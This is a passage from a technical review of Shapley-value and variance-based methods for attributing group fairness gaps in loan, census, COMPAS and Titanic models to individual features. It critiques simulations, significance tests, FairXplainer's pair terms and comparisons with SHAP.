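| D | Women's defaults under-recorded | No clear difference | None |
| E | Same as D, plus a purchase score that is a proxy for sex | Lower | Purchase score |
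| F | Same as E, plus women's job histories reported too short | No clear difference | Purchase score lowers it, job history raises it |
| G | Same as F, with sex as an input | Lower | Sex lowers it, job history raises it |

### Errors in the features

In scenario B, the code subtracts a random amount of up to 30,000 from each woman's reported income. The average reduction is about 15,000, compared with an average reported income of about 55,000 for men. In scenario C, it removes up to two late payments from each woman's record. In both scenarios, the contributions identified the correct feature and direction.

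These tests provide little evidence about whether the contributions are the right size. Lundberg presents the results as bar charts and does not calculate what each contribution should have been. The code also fixes the random seed, so the results for each scenario come from a single simulated dataset.

A more serious limit is that reported income would also contribute to the gap if women really earned less. The code has a setting for a real income difference, but none of the seven scenarios uses it. If the records are wrong, correcting them makes the model more accurate and narrows the gap. But if women do earn less, there is no error to correct, and the lender has to decide how to treat two groups whose risks differ. According to the SHAP article, the explanation alone cannot show which situation applies.

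In scenario B, women default as often as men, but the model predicts more defaults among them. If the income difference were real, women would default more often and the predictions would be roughly right. Comparing predicted with recorded defaults in each group can therefore help an analyst distinguish the two cases, provided that the default records are accurate.

Another option is to use causal knowledge from outside the model. *Privilege Scores* (2025) simulates 50 credit datasets of 1,000 people each from a known causal diagram, then generates a second world in which everyone's gender is set to male. It defines Shapley values for the difference between a person's predictions in the two worlds. This is straightforward when the researcher drew the diagram, but a bank would have to justify its own causal diagram.

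### Errors in the labels

Scenario D adds an error to the model's training outcomes. The code records the worst 40% of men as defaulters but only the worst 30% of women, so it omits a quarter of women's defaults. There is still no gap between men and women, and no feature contributes to one, because none of the four features carries information about sex and the model therefore cannot treat women differently. It should predict a default rate of about 35% for both groups, which is too low for both. An auditor who looked only at the gap and its contributions would miss this error.

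Scenario E adds a score for purchases of an invented brand, which has no bearing on repayment. The score averages 1 for women and 0 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group. The best guess of a person's sex from this score alone is right about 73% of the time. People with high scores have fewer recorded defaults, so the model lowers their predicted risk, and the purchase score accounts for the resulting gap. Its contribution shows how the bias reached the model, but the purchase data contain no error, so the bias originated elsewhere.

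In scenario F, women's job histories are also understated, by an average of one unit on a scale that runs to about 12. This makes women look riskier, while the missing defaults make them look safer. The two errors roughly cancel, so the average predictions show no measurable gap. The contributions show both errors clearly, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value.

This matters for individual applicants even if the averages agree. A woman who never buys the brand still has the short job history but doesn't benefit from a high purchase score, so her credit score is lower than it should be. The SHAP article adds that separate contributions can be statistically clearer than the total even when there is only one error, because they leave out variation from the other features.

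The cancellation is visible only because the two errors act through different features. If some employers overstated women's incomes and others understated them by the same amount, the contribution of reported income could be zero.

### Adding sex as an input

In scenario F, the analyst can't tell whether a contribution comes from an error in a feature or in the labels. In scenario G, Lundberg therefore retrains the model with sex as an input, for diagnosis only. The gap grows, and the purchase score's contribution moves to sex, while job history's contribution stays where it was. Lundberg concludes that all of the disparity assigned to the purchase score came from errors in the labels, and all of the disparity assigned to job history came from errors in that feature.

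The gap grows because the purchase score is an imperfect proxy for sex. In a linear model, the score would capture only about 28% of an effect of sex (the variance of sex, 0.25, divided by the variance of the score, 0.89). A model that includes sex as a feature can reproduce the whole difference in recorded defaults.

Lundberg's conclusion about the labels goes too far, however, because the model also uses sex to correct for errors in the job histories. Suppose the risk of default falls by 0.10 for each year in work, and women's records leave out one year. A woman with five recorded years has worked six, so a model that has sex as an input learns to subtract 0.10 from her predicted risk. Job history then contributes +0.10 to the gap and sex contributes −0.10, even though the labels are correct. If the labels also understated women's risk by 0.05, sex would contribute −0.15, and only a third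 of that would come from the labels. In scenario F, the model can also make this correction through the purchase score.

Tierny and colleagues give a formula for linear models that keeps track of such offsets. For two equally large groups, let $\gamma$ be the difference in average scores that comes directly from sex, and $d$ the difference that comes from the other features. The part of their unfairness measure that concerns averages is

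$$\frac{(\gamma+d)^2}{4}=\frac{\gamma^2}{4}+\frac{d^2}{4}+\frac{\gamma d}{2}$$

They call the last term an interaction, and it is negative when the two differences offset each other. It does not come from interactions between features, since the model only adds its inputs.

Adding sex also cannot distinguish biased labels from a real difference in outcomes, because sex would receive a similar negative contribution if women truly defaulted less often than men with the same features. The simulation rules out such a difference by design, but a bank cannot rule it out in its own data.

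The purchase score is also an unusually easy case of a proxy. It doesn't help predict repayment once the model has sex as an input, so its whole contribution can shift to sex. Income or postcode may predict repayment in their own right, in which case the model would keep using them.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested another diagnostic for telling proxies from faulty labels, using simulated patients and 16 disease-prediction tasks. The method, which does not use Shapley values, moves the known proxy columns towards the average of a reference group and observes how the model responds. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When the researchers gave it the wrong proxy columns, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was the source of the disparity, and its output contained no warning. An analyst who has overlooked a proxy could likewise get a wrong answer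 without warning.

Using a separate measure for each source of bias may be more dependable. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers injected each of the three problems in the title into real datasets, including US census data. They designed a measure for each problem, none based on Shapley values. Each measure rose with the problem it was designed for and stayed fairly flat for the other two.

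### Simulations with a known interaction

Lundberg's simulation does not test interactions at all. The published code sets the maximum depth of each tree to one, so every tree makes a single split on a single feature. The model adds up 500 such trees to get the log-odds, and the result is a sum of one curve per feature:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

Under marginal removal, every pairwise interaction index on this scale is zero, and each feature's contribution is the difference between the two groups' averages of $h_i$. Default depends on a product of the four hidden qualities, but taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so an additive model can still fit the data reasonably well. Such a model can also hide a gap that requires both of two features, as the additive score with an approval threshold did in the earlier two-feature example.

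Later simulations include known interactions, but they check explanations of single predictions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) uses functions of eight inputs, such as $x_1+x_2+5x_3x_4$, and tests whether the pairs that truly interact receive the largest interaction values. It first explains the functions themselves, then random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks trained on 3,000 examples.

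One of the indices, k-SII, uses the same formula for pairs as SHAP interaction values, and it ranked the pairs perfectly on the true functions. On the trained models, 94 to 95% of the pairs it ranked highest were correct, and the fast tree algorithm for SHAP interaction values reached 91% on the two tree-based models. Some of the errors came from the models, which had learned small interactions absent from the data. The training data contained very little noise, so accuracy would probably be lower on loan data.

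Oh also found that one cannot tell from an interaction value how two features act together. Suppose half of all applicants have savings and, independently, half have a guarantor. One bank approves anyone with either, and its applicant has both. Another bank requires both, and its applicant has only savings. The interaction value is −0.25 for each applicant, but the two features are substitutes at the first bank, while at the second the savings don't help because the guarantor is missing. In Oh's tests, a rule based on the feature's main effect and its interaction value never identified either situation correctly. Accounting for the other features' contributions raised overall accuracy from about 50% to as much as 91% for k-SII.

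Even when the formula is known, there may be no single correct way to divide a joint effect. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses the function $x_1x_2^2+x_3$ and raises all three inputs from 0 to 1. The first two inputs jointly add 1 to the output. The usual Shapley split gives each of them 1/2, but a method that raises both gradually at the same rate gives 1/3 to the first and 2/3 to the second. *Aumann-SHAP* treats the second answer as the ground truth and the equal split as biased. But the second answer depends on the path chosen between the two points, so the test shows that the algorithm computes its own definition correctly, not that the definition is right.

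No published simulation appears to build in a feature interaction that creates a gap between groups and then check whether an index recovers it. Two other simulations come close. Rahul and colleagues built interactions between identities into language-model answers, as described earlier, but did not use a Shapley index or study input features. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) uses an agent-based loan simulation that gives two groups different feature values.

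Oh's results give some reason to expect an index to succeed, because the interaction part of a gap is a difference between averages of individual values. However, small false interactions in individual predictions cancel out of that difference only if their average is the same in both groups, which is not guaranteed when a model has far fewer training examples from one group.

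## Experiments on census, credit and court data

Most published decompositions of real gaps use the same few public datasets. The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS dataset is used to predict reoffending, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. Nobody knows the true contributions to the gap in any of these datasets, but researchers can still check whether the estimated contributions add up to the gap and whether different methods agree.

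### The two-stage Shapley method

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues apply the Shapley value twice. In the first stage, the players are the groups, here men and women. The value of a set of people is the model's true positive rate among them divided by the rate of a random classifier, which is 0.5. The empty set has the value 0. Men's share is then

$$\varphi_{\text{men}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{both})+v(\text{men})-v(\text{women})\bigr]$$

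and women's share swaps the last two terms. Subtracting women's share from men's leaves $v(\text{men})-v(\text{women})$. The first stage therefore gives the ordinary gap in true positive rates, divided by 0.5.

In the second stage, the players are the features. The analyst computes each group's share for every subset of features, then uses Shapley values to divide that group's share among the features. A feature's contribution to the gap is its contribution to men's share minus its contribution to women's share, and these differences add up to the gap.

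In the Adult experiment, the researchers averaged the predictions of five standard classifiers that used only age, years of education, weekly working hours and marital status. Men's share was 1.047 and women's was 0.565, a difference of 0.482. This corresponds to true positive rates of about 0.84 for men and 0.60 for women, a gap of 0.24.

The significance test for the first stage reduces to the standard comparison of two proportions:

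$$Z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the two true positive rates, $\hat p$ is the rate for both groups combined, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of high earners in the test data (2,862 men and 501 women). $Z$ is about 12.6, above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

For a single feature $k$, with contributions $C_1^k$ and $C_2^k$ to the two shares, the test statistic is

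$$Z_k=\frac{C_1^k-C_2^k}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(C_1^k)+\operatorname{Var}(C_2^k)-2\operatorname{Cov}(C_1^k,C_2^k)}}$$

The table gives the results in the method's own units. Halving them gives contributions to the gap in true positive rates.

| Feature | Men's share | Women's share | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 | 0.366 to 0.493 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 | 0.217 to 0.344 |
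| Education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 | −0.035 to 0.169 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 | −0.439 to −0.152 |

Age and hours widen the gap, marital status offsets part of it, and education's contribution is not significant. Marital status raises the true positive rate in both groups, but more for women.

As with the group means discussed earlier, the signs in the two middle columns depend on the baseline. If the empty set had the value of a random classifier instead of 0, every entry in those two columns would fall by 0.125, and education's contribution to women's share would change from 0.114 to −0.011.

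### Five allocation rules and a vote

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeat the analysis with four other rules for dividing a total. All four satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but not the null player axiom, so they can give credit to a feature that adds nothing.

- Equal Surplus gives each feature what it achieves alone, then divides the remainder equally.
- The Consensus value is the average of the Shapley value and Equal Surplus.
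- The Solidarity value shares marginal contributions among the members of each set.
- The least-squares prenucleolus chooses shares that fit the values of all subsets as evenly as possible.

A feature counts as a source of unfairness if at least three of the five rules find a significant difference at the 5% level.

| Rule | Age | Weekly hours | Education | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.430 | 0.281 | 0.067 (n.s.) | −0.296 |
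| Equal Surplus | 0.817 | 0.218 | −0.152 (n.s.) | −0.402 |
| Consensus | 0.624 | 0.250 | −0.043 (n.s.) | −0.349 |
| Least-squares prenucleolus | 0.409 | 0.288 | 0.076 (n.s.) | −0.292 |
| Solidarity | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.042 | −0.019 (n.s.) |

"n.s." marks differences that are not significant. Age and hours win all five votes, marital status wins four, and education wins one. The Solidarity figures sum to only 0.241 because that rule also halves the difference between the groups in the first stage.

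The vote shows that the signs for age and hours do not depend on the allocation rule. It adds little statistical certainty, because all five rules use the same predictions for the same people, and the Consensus value is the average of two of the other rules' values. The 5% error rate applies to each rule separately, not to the majority decision.

To check the standard-error formula, the researchers resampled the test data 1,000 times. The formula took about 8 minutes for all five rules together, while resampling took 78 to 99 minutes per rule. They report that the two methods agree on significance except for education under Equal Surplus and Consensus. However, the methods also disagree for education under the least-squares rule. The interval there is −0.025 to 0.178 with the formula and 0.020 to 0.133 with resampling, so only the resampling interval excludes zero.

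### Contributions at every threshold

The two-stage results describe a single threshold. Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers*, calculate contributions over the whole range of thresholds. They leave the protected attribute out and train a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on every subset of the remaining features. The value of a subset $S$ at threshold $t$ is

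$$v_t(S)=F_t(S)-F_t(\emptyset)$$

where $F_t(S)$ is the chosen measure of unfairness and $F_t(\emptyset)$ is its value for a random classifier. Replacing $F_t$ with one group's true or false positive rate gives that group's contributions separately.

The retraining approach described earlier needs much more computation as features are added, requiring 127 models for seven features and 1,023 for ten. Five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, multiplies these numbers by five.

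The researchers compared 5,048 Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate at every threshold. Age category contributed the most to this gap and widened it at every threshold, while the contributions of prior offences and charge severity varied widely between folds. Among defendants under 25, 66% reoffended and 70% were Black. Among those over 45, 24% reoffended and 42% were Black. A model that predicts more reoffending by young people will therefore wrongly flag more Black defendants, even without race as an input.

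The gap in false positive rates was about half as large at a threshold of 0.35 as at the usual 0.5, and it was close to zero at 0.8. The gap shrinks partly because it must reach zero when a model flags everyone or nobody. At 0.8 the model flags few defendants, and Pelegrina and colleagues note that it probably misses more of those who reoffend.

In a second experiment, a classifier predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam on their first attempt. White students were much more likely than others to receive a positive prediction, and law school admission test scores contributed most to the difference. Men and women, however, received positive predictions at almost the same rate at every threshold, and every feature's contribution to the gender gap was close to zero.

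On the Adult dataset, the researchers measured unfairness by adding the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates between men and women. Marital status and relationship contributed most to this measure. Relationship is a close proxy for sex, since its categories include "husband" and "wife". When the researchers trained a model without these two features, unfairness fell across the range of thresholds, but they did not examine how much accuracy the model lost.

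The researchers discarded cases at random until both outcomes were equally common, so the thresholds in this study do not correspond directly to real probabilities. About a quarter of the people in the Adult dataset are high earners, so a well-calibrated score of 0.5 in the balanced data corresponds to a real probability of about 0.25.

### Conflicting signs for marital status

Marital status widens the gap between men and women in one study of the Adult dataset and narrows it in the other. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues present age and working hours as sources of unfairness in addition to the marital status effect that Pelegrina and colleagues found, but they do not discuss the reversal of that effect between the two studies.

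Pelegrina and colleagues used ten features instead of four, including relationship, which overlaps heavily with marital status. They also combined two error rates and took absolute values, which can distort contributions. The coding of marital status does not explain the disagreement, because both studies grouped it into the same three categories (married, never married and other).

Under the Equal Surplus rule, the difference between two features' contributions equals the difference between the gaps of two classifiers that each use only one of those features. The contributions of age and marital status differ by 1.219, or 0.61 in ordinary units, so a classifier using age alone should have a gap in true positive rates 0.61 larger than one using marital status alone. Training the two classifiers would show whether this very large difference is real. Until someone does this, the negative sign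 for marital status is weak evidence that the feature reduces the disparity.

### A small SHAP value for race

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) presents an extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor, that trains a small neural network on a dataset and reports on the network's fairness. On the Adult dataset, the network had access to age, race, sex and native country as well as the other features. The fairness results come from 500 people in the test data.

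Education had the highest SHAP importance, at 0.891 in log-odds, followed by age at 0.690 and marital status at 0.688. Race had an importance of only 0.010, but one racial group received high-income predictions at 0.564 times the rate of the other, well below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari conclude that race affects the predictions indirectly, through correlated features.

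The proxy explanation fits the earlier examples, in which marginal removal gave no credit to a protected attribute that the model did not use. But SHAP importance measures the size of a feature's effect on scores, while the parity ratio compares decisions between groups. SHAP importance also averages over everyone, so race could change the log-odds by 0.10 for only a tenth of the people and have an importance of 0.01. Dividing the racial gap among the features would test the proxy explanation directly, but the researchers did not report doing this.

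The ratio is also limited by how the tool groups people. It splits them in two by whether an attribute's numerical value is above zero. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari acknowledge that this suits attributes with two values, but race has five categories in Adult. The tool also analyses its own network, so a developer's final model could give different results.

Another of the tool's measures classed 96% of the 500 people as subject to discrimination. For each person, the tool changes the protected attributes while keeping the other features fixed, averages the predicted probabilities and computes the entropy of that average. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest, at 1 bit, when the probability is 0.5. If the network gave a person a probability of 0.5 whatever their race or sex, the entropy would be 1 bit even though the protected attributes had no effect. The entropy exceeds the tool's threshold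 of 0.1 bits whenever the average probability is between about 1.3% and 98.7%.

On German Credit, the tool classed every applicant analysed as subject to discrimination, with a mean entropy of 0.935 bits. But when it changed age and sex, each applicant's lowest predicted probability was on average 94% of their highest. The high entropy may mostly reflect uncertain predictions, so it does not show that discrimination is severe.

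### Fairness influence functions

Shapley values give each feature a single number. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, divide the gap between groups into separate terms for single features, pairs and larger combinations. They call these terms fairness influence functions.

The method starts from the variance of a yes-or-no decision. If a group's approval rate is $p_a$, the variance of its decisions is $V_a=p_a(1-p_a)$, so the rate equals $V_a/(1-p_a)$. If group 0 has the higher rate, the gap is

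$$p_0-p_1=\frac{V_0}{1-p_0}-\frac{V_1}{1-p_1}$$

In the bank's original data, the variance is 0.24 for orange applicants and 0.21 for blue ones. Dividing these variances by 0.4 and 0.7 gives the approval rates of 0.60 and 0.30.

Next, the analyst divides the variance within each group. The term for feature $i$ is the variance in decisions that it explains alone, and the term for a pair is what the two features explain together minus their separate terms:

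$$V_{a,i}=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[\hat Y\mid X_i,A=a]\bigr)$$

$$V_{a,ij}=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[\hat Y\mid X_i,X_j,A=a]\bigr)-V_{a,i}-V_{a,j}$$

Larger sets follow the same pattern. The influence of any set $S$ is the difference between its scaled variances in the two groups:

$$w_S=\frac{V_{0,S}}{1-p_0}-\frac{V_{1,S}}{1-p_1}$$

The influences sum to the gap because the variance terms sum to each group's total variance.

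Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 1,000 young and 1,000 elderly applicants for health insurance. Young people tend to be fitter, and elderly people tend to have higher incomes. The first decision tree approves applicants with a fitness of at least 0.61 if their income is at least 0.29. Less fit applicants need an income of at least 0.69. The tree approves 69.5% of young applicants and 16.5% of elderly ones, a gap of 53 percentage points. Lowering the income requirement for less fit applicants to 0.55 in the second tree cuts the gap to 0.1 percentage points.

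| Term | First tree | Corrected tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.355 | 0.322 |
| Income | 0.098 | −0.388 |
| Fitness and income together | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Sum | 0.507 | 0.004 |
| Actual gap | 0.530 | 0.001 |

The sum for the first tree differs from the gap by 0.023 because the method estimates the terms from data, and rounding affects the last digit. The large negative value for income correctly reflects the change to the tree, which now approves many elderly people because of their income.

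### What the variance terms measure

Influence functions and Shapley contributions both sum to the gap in approval rates, but they can divide it among the features very differently. A group's total scaled variance equals its approval rate, so a feature's influence is the share of variance it explains in group 0 times that group's approval rate, minus the same product for group 1. This influence depends on how well the feature separates approved from refused applicants within each group.

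The result can therefore change when the analyst explains refusals instead of approvals. Suppose employment history explains 50% of the variance among orange applicants and 20% among blue ones, and the approval rates are 0.6 and 0.3. Its influence on the approval gap is $0.5\times0.6-0.2\times0.3=0.24$, most of the 0.30 total. The refusal rates are 0.4 and 0.7, so the refusal gap is also 0.30, with the blue group higher, but employment history's influence on it is $0.2\times0.7-0.5\times0.4=-0.06$. The same feature appears to cause most of the approval gap and to reduce the refusal gap, even though both gaps describe the same decisions. Shapley contributions to a signed gap keep the same meaning, because switching from approvals to refusals only reverses every sign.

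The pair terms also differ from pairwise interaction indices. In the earlier example, where the gap needs both features, the interaction index assigned the whole gap of 0.5 to the pair. But either feature alone predicts every decision in the orange group, and decisions in the blue group have no variance because the bank refuses everyone. The influence functions are therefore 0.5 for each feature and −0.5 for the pair. The pair's value is negative because the features overlap within the orange group, not because of how the bank combines them.

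A more serious problem arises when a model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Decisions then don't vary within either group, and the formula for the favoured group becomes zero divided by zero. In this case, Ghosh and colleagues set every feature's influence to zero and assign the whole disparity to the protected attribute.

But a model can produce this result without using the protected attribute. The earlier score built from two duplicate proxies is 1 for every orange applicant and 0 for every blue applicant. If the bank approves everyone with a score of 1, the gap is 1, the largest possible, and each proxy has a Shapley contribution of 0.5. The influence functions are all zero, so they don't sum to the gap or identify the proxies.

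### Pair terms on COMPAS and other data

Ghosh and colleagues' program, FairXplainer, estimates the variance terms by fitting smooth curves to the model's decisions, first for single features and then for pairs, because computing the terms exactly would require the full distribution of the features in each group. In most experiments it stops at pairs.

The COMPAS experiment used a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of reoffending. The model predicted reoffending 17.4 percentage points more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. The estimated terms sum to 0.145 instead of the full gap of 0.174.

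| Term | Influence on the gap |
|---|---|
| Prior offences | 0.100 |
| Sex with age | −0.077 |
| Sex with severity of charge | −0.040 |
| Age with prior offences | 0.026 |
| Age | 0.015 |
| Juvenile felonies with severity of charge | 0.013 |
| Sex with juvenile misdemeanours | 0.012 |
| All unlisted terms | 0.096 |

Prior offences are the largest single source, but the unlisted terms together contribute almost as much. Eight features give 36 single and pair terms, and the chart lists only seven, so readers cannot tell where about two thirds of the estimated total comes from.

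Ghosh and colleagues see the pair terms as an advantage over methods that score features one at a time. Three of their four largest terms (prior offences alone, age with sex, and age with prior offences) also match a published set of simple rules for the same data. However, a logistic regression has no interactions on the log-odds scale unless someone adds them as features, so the pair terms must come from the threshold, from correlations between features or from estimation error.

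The Titanic results give reason to suspect estimation error. Ghosh and colleagues used a neural network to predict who survived the sinking, with sex as the protected attribute, and found a gap of 0.83. FairXplainer gave the pair of sex and fare an influence of −0.752. This term should be zero by definition, because sex does not vary within a group of men or a group of women, so it cannot explain any variance there. The unlisted terms sum to 3.212, almost four times the gap.

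A similar impossible term appears for Adult, where both race and sex defined the groups. The pair of sex and capital gains received −0.078, about the same size as the −0.077 for sex and age on COMPAS. The COMPAS term is possible, because the groups there differ by race and sex varies within each. But with errors this large, −0.077 is not safe to treat as an established effect.

Other analyses of COMPAS also differ on the importance of age. Pelegrina and colleagues found that age category contributed most to the gap in false positive rates, whereas the influence functions give age alone a value of only 0.015. When Ghosh and colleagues applied Lundberg's SHAP method to their own model, age and prior offences received nearly equal values, 0.191 and 0.189. The studies explain different quantities, so they don't give a single ranking of features for COMPAS.

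### Does SHAP miss the gap?

Ghosh and colleagues argue that averaging SHAP values does not approximate the gap accurately. They added up each method's terms and compared the sum with the actual gap. The table shows their median errors for three types of model. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary and scores each case by its position relative to that boundary.

| Dataset | Method | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
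|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | SHAP | 2.018 | 1.000 | 0.018 |
| | FairXplainer with pairs | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.079 |
| German Credit | SHAP | 0.361 | 0.676 | 0.000 |
| | FairXplainer with pairs | Timed out | Timed out | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.468 | 0.360 | 0.041 |
| | FairXplainer with pairs | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.055 |
| Adult | SHAP | 2.751 | 0.963 | 0.027 |
| | FairXplainer with pairs | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.081 |

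Two of the SHAP errors, 2.018 and 2.751, are too large for SHAP to have been explaining decisions or probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues measure the gap as a number between 0 and 1. SHAP values for decisions or probabilities would sum to a difference between −1 and 1, so the error could not exceed 2.

The most likely explanation is that SHAP used log-odds for the logistic regressions. Ghosh and colleagues do not state the output scale, but SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* gives log-odds as the unit for this type of model. Lundberg's fairness analysis in SHAP's documentation also uses log-odds.

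The decision tree results support this explanation. With the default settings that Ghosh and colleagues used, a tree keeps splitting until nearly every final branch contains only one outcome. Its probabilities are then almost always 0 or 1, so explaining the probability is nearly the same as explaining the decision. SHAP's errors on trees are at most 0.041 and are smaller than FairXplainer's on all four datasets. The pattern is the same for equalized odds, where SHAP's errors reach 1.697 for logistic regression but are at most 0.074 for trees.

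The large errors are therefore weak evidence of how well SHAP explains a gap. If SHAP is applied to the decision itself, its contributions sum to the gap, apart from sampling error. Even a correct sum doesn't show that the individual contributions are right, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true values for these datasets.

FairXplainer was faster than SHAP when it left out pairwise interactions. Within a limit of 300 seconds, it finished all 480 test cases, while SHAP finished 360 and produced no results for neural networks. Including pairwise interactions made FairXplainer much slower. It solved 41 cases within 10 seconds, compared with 443 without them.

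FairXplainer also covers predictive parity, which the Shapley method of Begley and colleagues does not. For this, it decomposes the variance in real outcomes among people who received the same prediction. The result shows which features are related to those outcomes, not how the model reached its decisions.

### Setting coefficients to zero

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a feature's influence predicts how the gap changes when the model stops using that feature. They took logistic regressions trained on COMPAS and Adult, set one coefficient at a time to zero and measured the change. They then correlated these changes with the features' contributions, first for the two most influential features and then for larger sets of up to six. FairXplainer's values correlated more strongly with the changes than SHAP's did, especially for the most influential features.

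This is some evidence in favour of influence functions, but the test has weaknesses. A correlation based on two features is always 1 or −1 unless one quantity does not vary, so the smallest sets provide little information. SHAP was also at a disadvantage if its values were in log-odds, because the test measures changes in decisions.

The third weakness is that setting a coefficient to zero has the same effect as giving everyone a value of zero for that feature. If the feature is age and its average is 35, this moves every score in the same direction and can change the number of people above the threshold in both groups, so the gap may change even if the groups have the same age distribution. Replacing the feature with its average would avoid this shift. The test would still measure the effect of removing one feature while keeping all the others, whereas a Shapley value averages the feature's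 effect over every order of removal.

### COMPAS after reweighing and after an attack

Ghosh and colleagues also applied their method to COMPAS models trained on altered data. Reweighing reduced the gap only from 0.174 to 0.151. When the researchers attacked the model by adding harmful examples to the training data, the gap increased to 0.502.

| Term | Original model | After reweighing | After the attack |
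|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 0.100 | 0.112 | −0.080 |
| Sex with age | −0.077 | Not listed | −0.232 |
| Sex with severity of charge | −0.040 | −0.030 | −0.275 |
| Age with prior offences | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.142 |
| Age | 0.015 | Not listed | 0.286 |
| All unlisted terms | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.400 |
| Estimated total | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.418 |
| Actual gap | 0.174 | 0.151 | 0.502 |

The table omits a few smaller terms that the charts name, so its columns do not add up to the estimated totals.

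The influence of prior offences rose slightly after reweighing. The term for sex and age had been −0.077. It is not on the reweighed model's chart, which lists terms in order of size down to 0.009, so its size is now at most 0.009. The unlisted terms fell by 0.074. These changes are much larger than the 0.023 fall in the gap, so either reweighing rearranged the sources of the disparity or the estimates are unstable. The reweighed model also has a term of −0.014 for age and race, which by definition should be zero when race defines the groups. This term is larger in size than the increase for prior offences.

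After the attack, the seven terms named in the chart nearly cancel and sum to 0.019. Almost all of the estimated gap comes from unlisted terms, so the chart does not show how the attack worked.

Reweighing can have a much larger relative effect on other data than on COMPAS. The online tutorial *auditing fairness* uses FairXplainer to study a logistic regression that predicts employment among people aged 20 to 60 in 2018 census data from Alabama. Reweighing reduced the gap between men and women from 0.043 to 0.009, a fall of 79%, compared with 13% on COMPAS. However, the starting gap in Alabama was a quarter as large.

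## How attributions change when a model is mitigated

A mitigated model can close a gap by no longer using the features that caused it, or by still using them and offsetting their effect with something else. These two kinds of model can have the same gap but treat individuals very differently, which is why comparing the contributions before and after mitigation is useful. On COMPAS, reweighing seemed to change individual terms far more than the gap, but the estimates were too noisy to interpret. The Adult census data allow clearer comparisons.

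### Explaining a correction on its own

Begley and colleagues leave the original model $f$ unchanged and train a second model that corrects it:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$$

Adding two outputs directly could give a probability above 1 or below 0, so the second model works on the log-odds scale. It produces a shift $s(x)$, and the correction $\delta$ is the change in probability that results:

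$$\delta(x)=\sigma\bigl(\sigma^{-1}(f(x))+s(x)\bigr)-f(x)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. By the linearity axiom, each feature's contribution to the new gap is its contribution in the original model plus its contribution in the correction:

$$\Phi_i(f_{\text{new}})=\Phi_i(f)+\Phi_i(\delta)$$

Suppose a bank gives every applicant a score of 0.2 and adds 0.5 for home owners. Half the applicants are men and half are women. 60% of the men and 20% of the women own a home, so men average 0.50 and women 0.30. The bank could close this gap by adding 0.20 to every woman's score. It could also close it by dropping the points for home ownership and giving everyone 0.40.

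| Contribution to the gap | Original model | Correction 1: points for women | Result 1 | Correction 2: no points for owners | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Sex | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

Both results have a gap of zero, but their contributions differ. In the first, a woman who owns a home scores 0.90 and a man who owns one scores 0.70, while in the second everyone scores the same.

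The correction's contributions need careful interpretation because a shift in log-odds changes some probabilities more than others. A shift of −1 lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.27, but a score of 0.90 only to 0.77. Even if the shift depends only on sex, the resulting change in probability also depends on the features behind the original score, so those features may receive part of the credit.

The difference between any two models is itself a function of their inputs, so an analyst can use the same subtraction to explain the change from an original model to a separately trained replacement. The two models only need to be explained with the same output scale, removal rule and background data. The practical advantages of the additive method are that it works even if the developer can only query the original model over a network, or if that model is a set of hand-written rules.

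### Parity by compensation

Begley and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted high incomes from 12 features of the Adult data, including sex. They trained the correction adversarially and calculated contributions for the original model, the correction and the corrected model.

They also divided each model's accuracy among the features, using the probability that the model gives to a person's true outcome as the value function. The contributions sum to the average of this probability minus a baseline, which is what the average would be if each score were paired with a random person's outcome. If a quarter of people have high incomes and the average score is 0.25, the baseline is 0.625.

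In the original model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature, but it also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. The correction reduced the accuracy gained from sex, marital status and relationship, and changes in the effects of these three features greatly narrowed the gap. In the corrected model, marital status and other features still favoured men, but sex and relationship almost exactly offset them.

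The corrected network is therefore closer to the first result in the home-ownership example than to the second. It still uses proxies and reaches parity by offsetting their effect. Two people who differ only in sex can get different scores, and an unmarried man may lose points to balance an advantage that only married men have. This offsetting cannot be seen from the gap alone, and whether it is acceptable depends on one's view of fairness.

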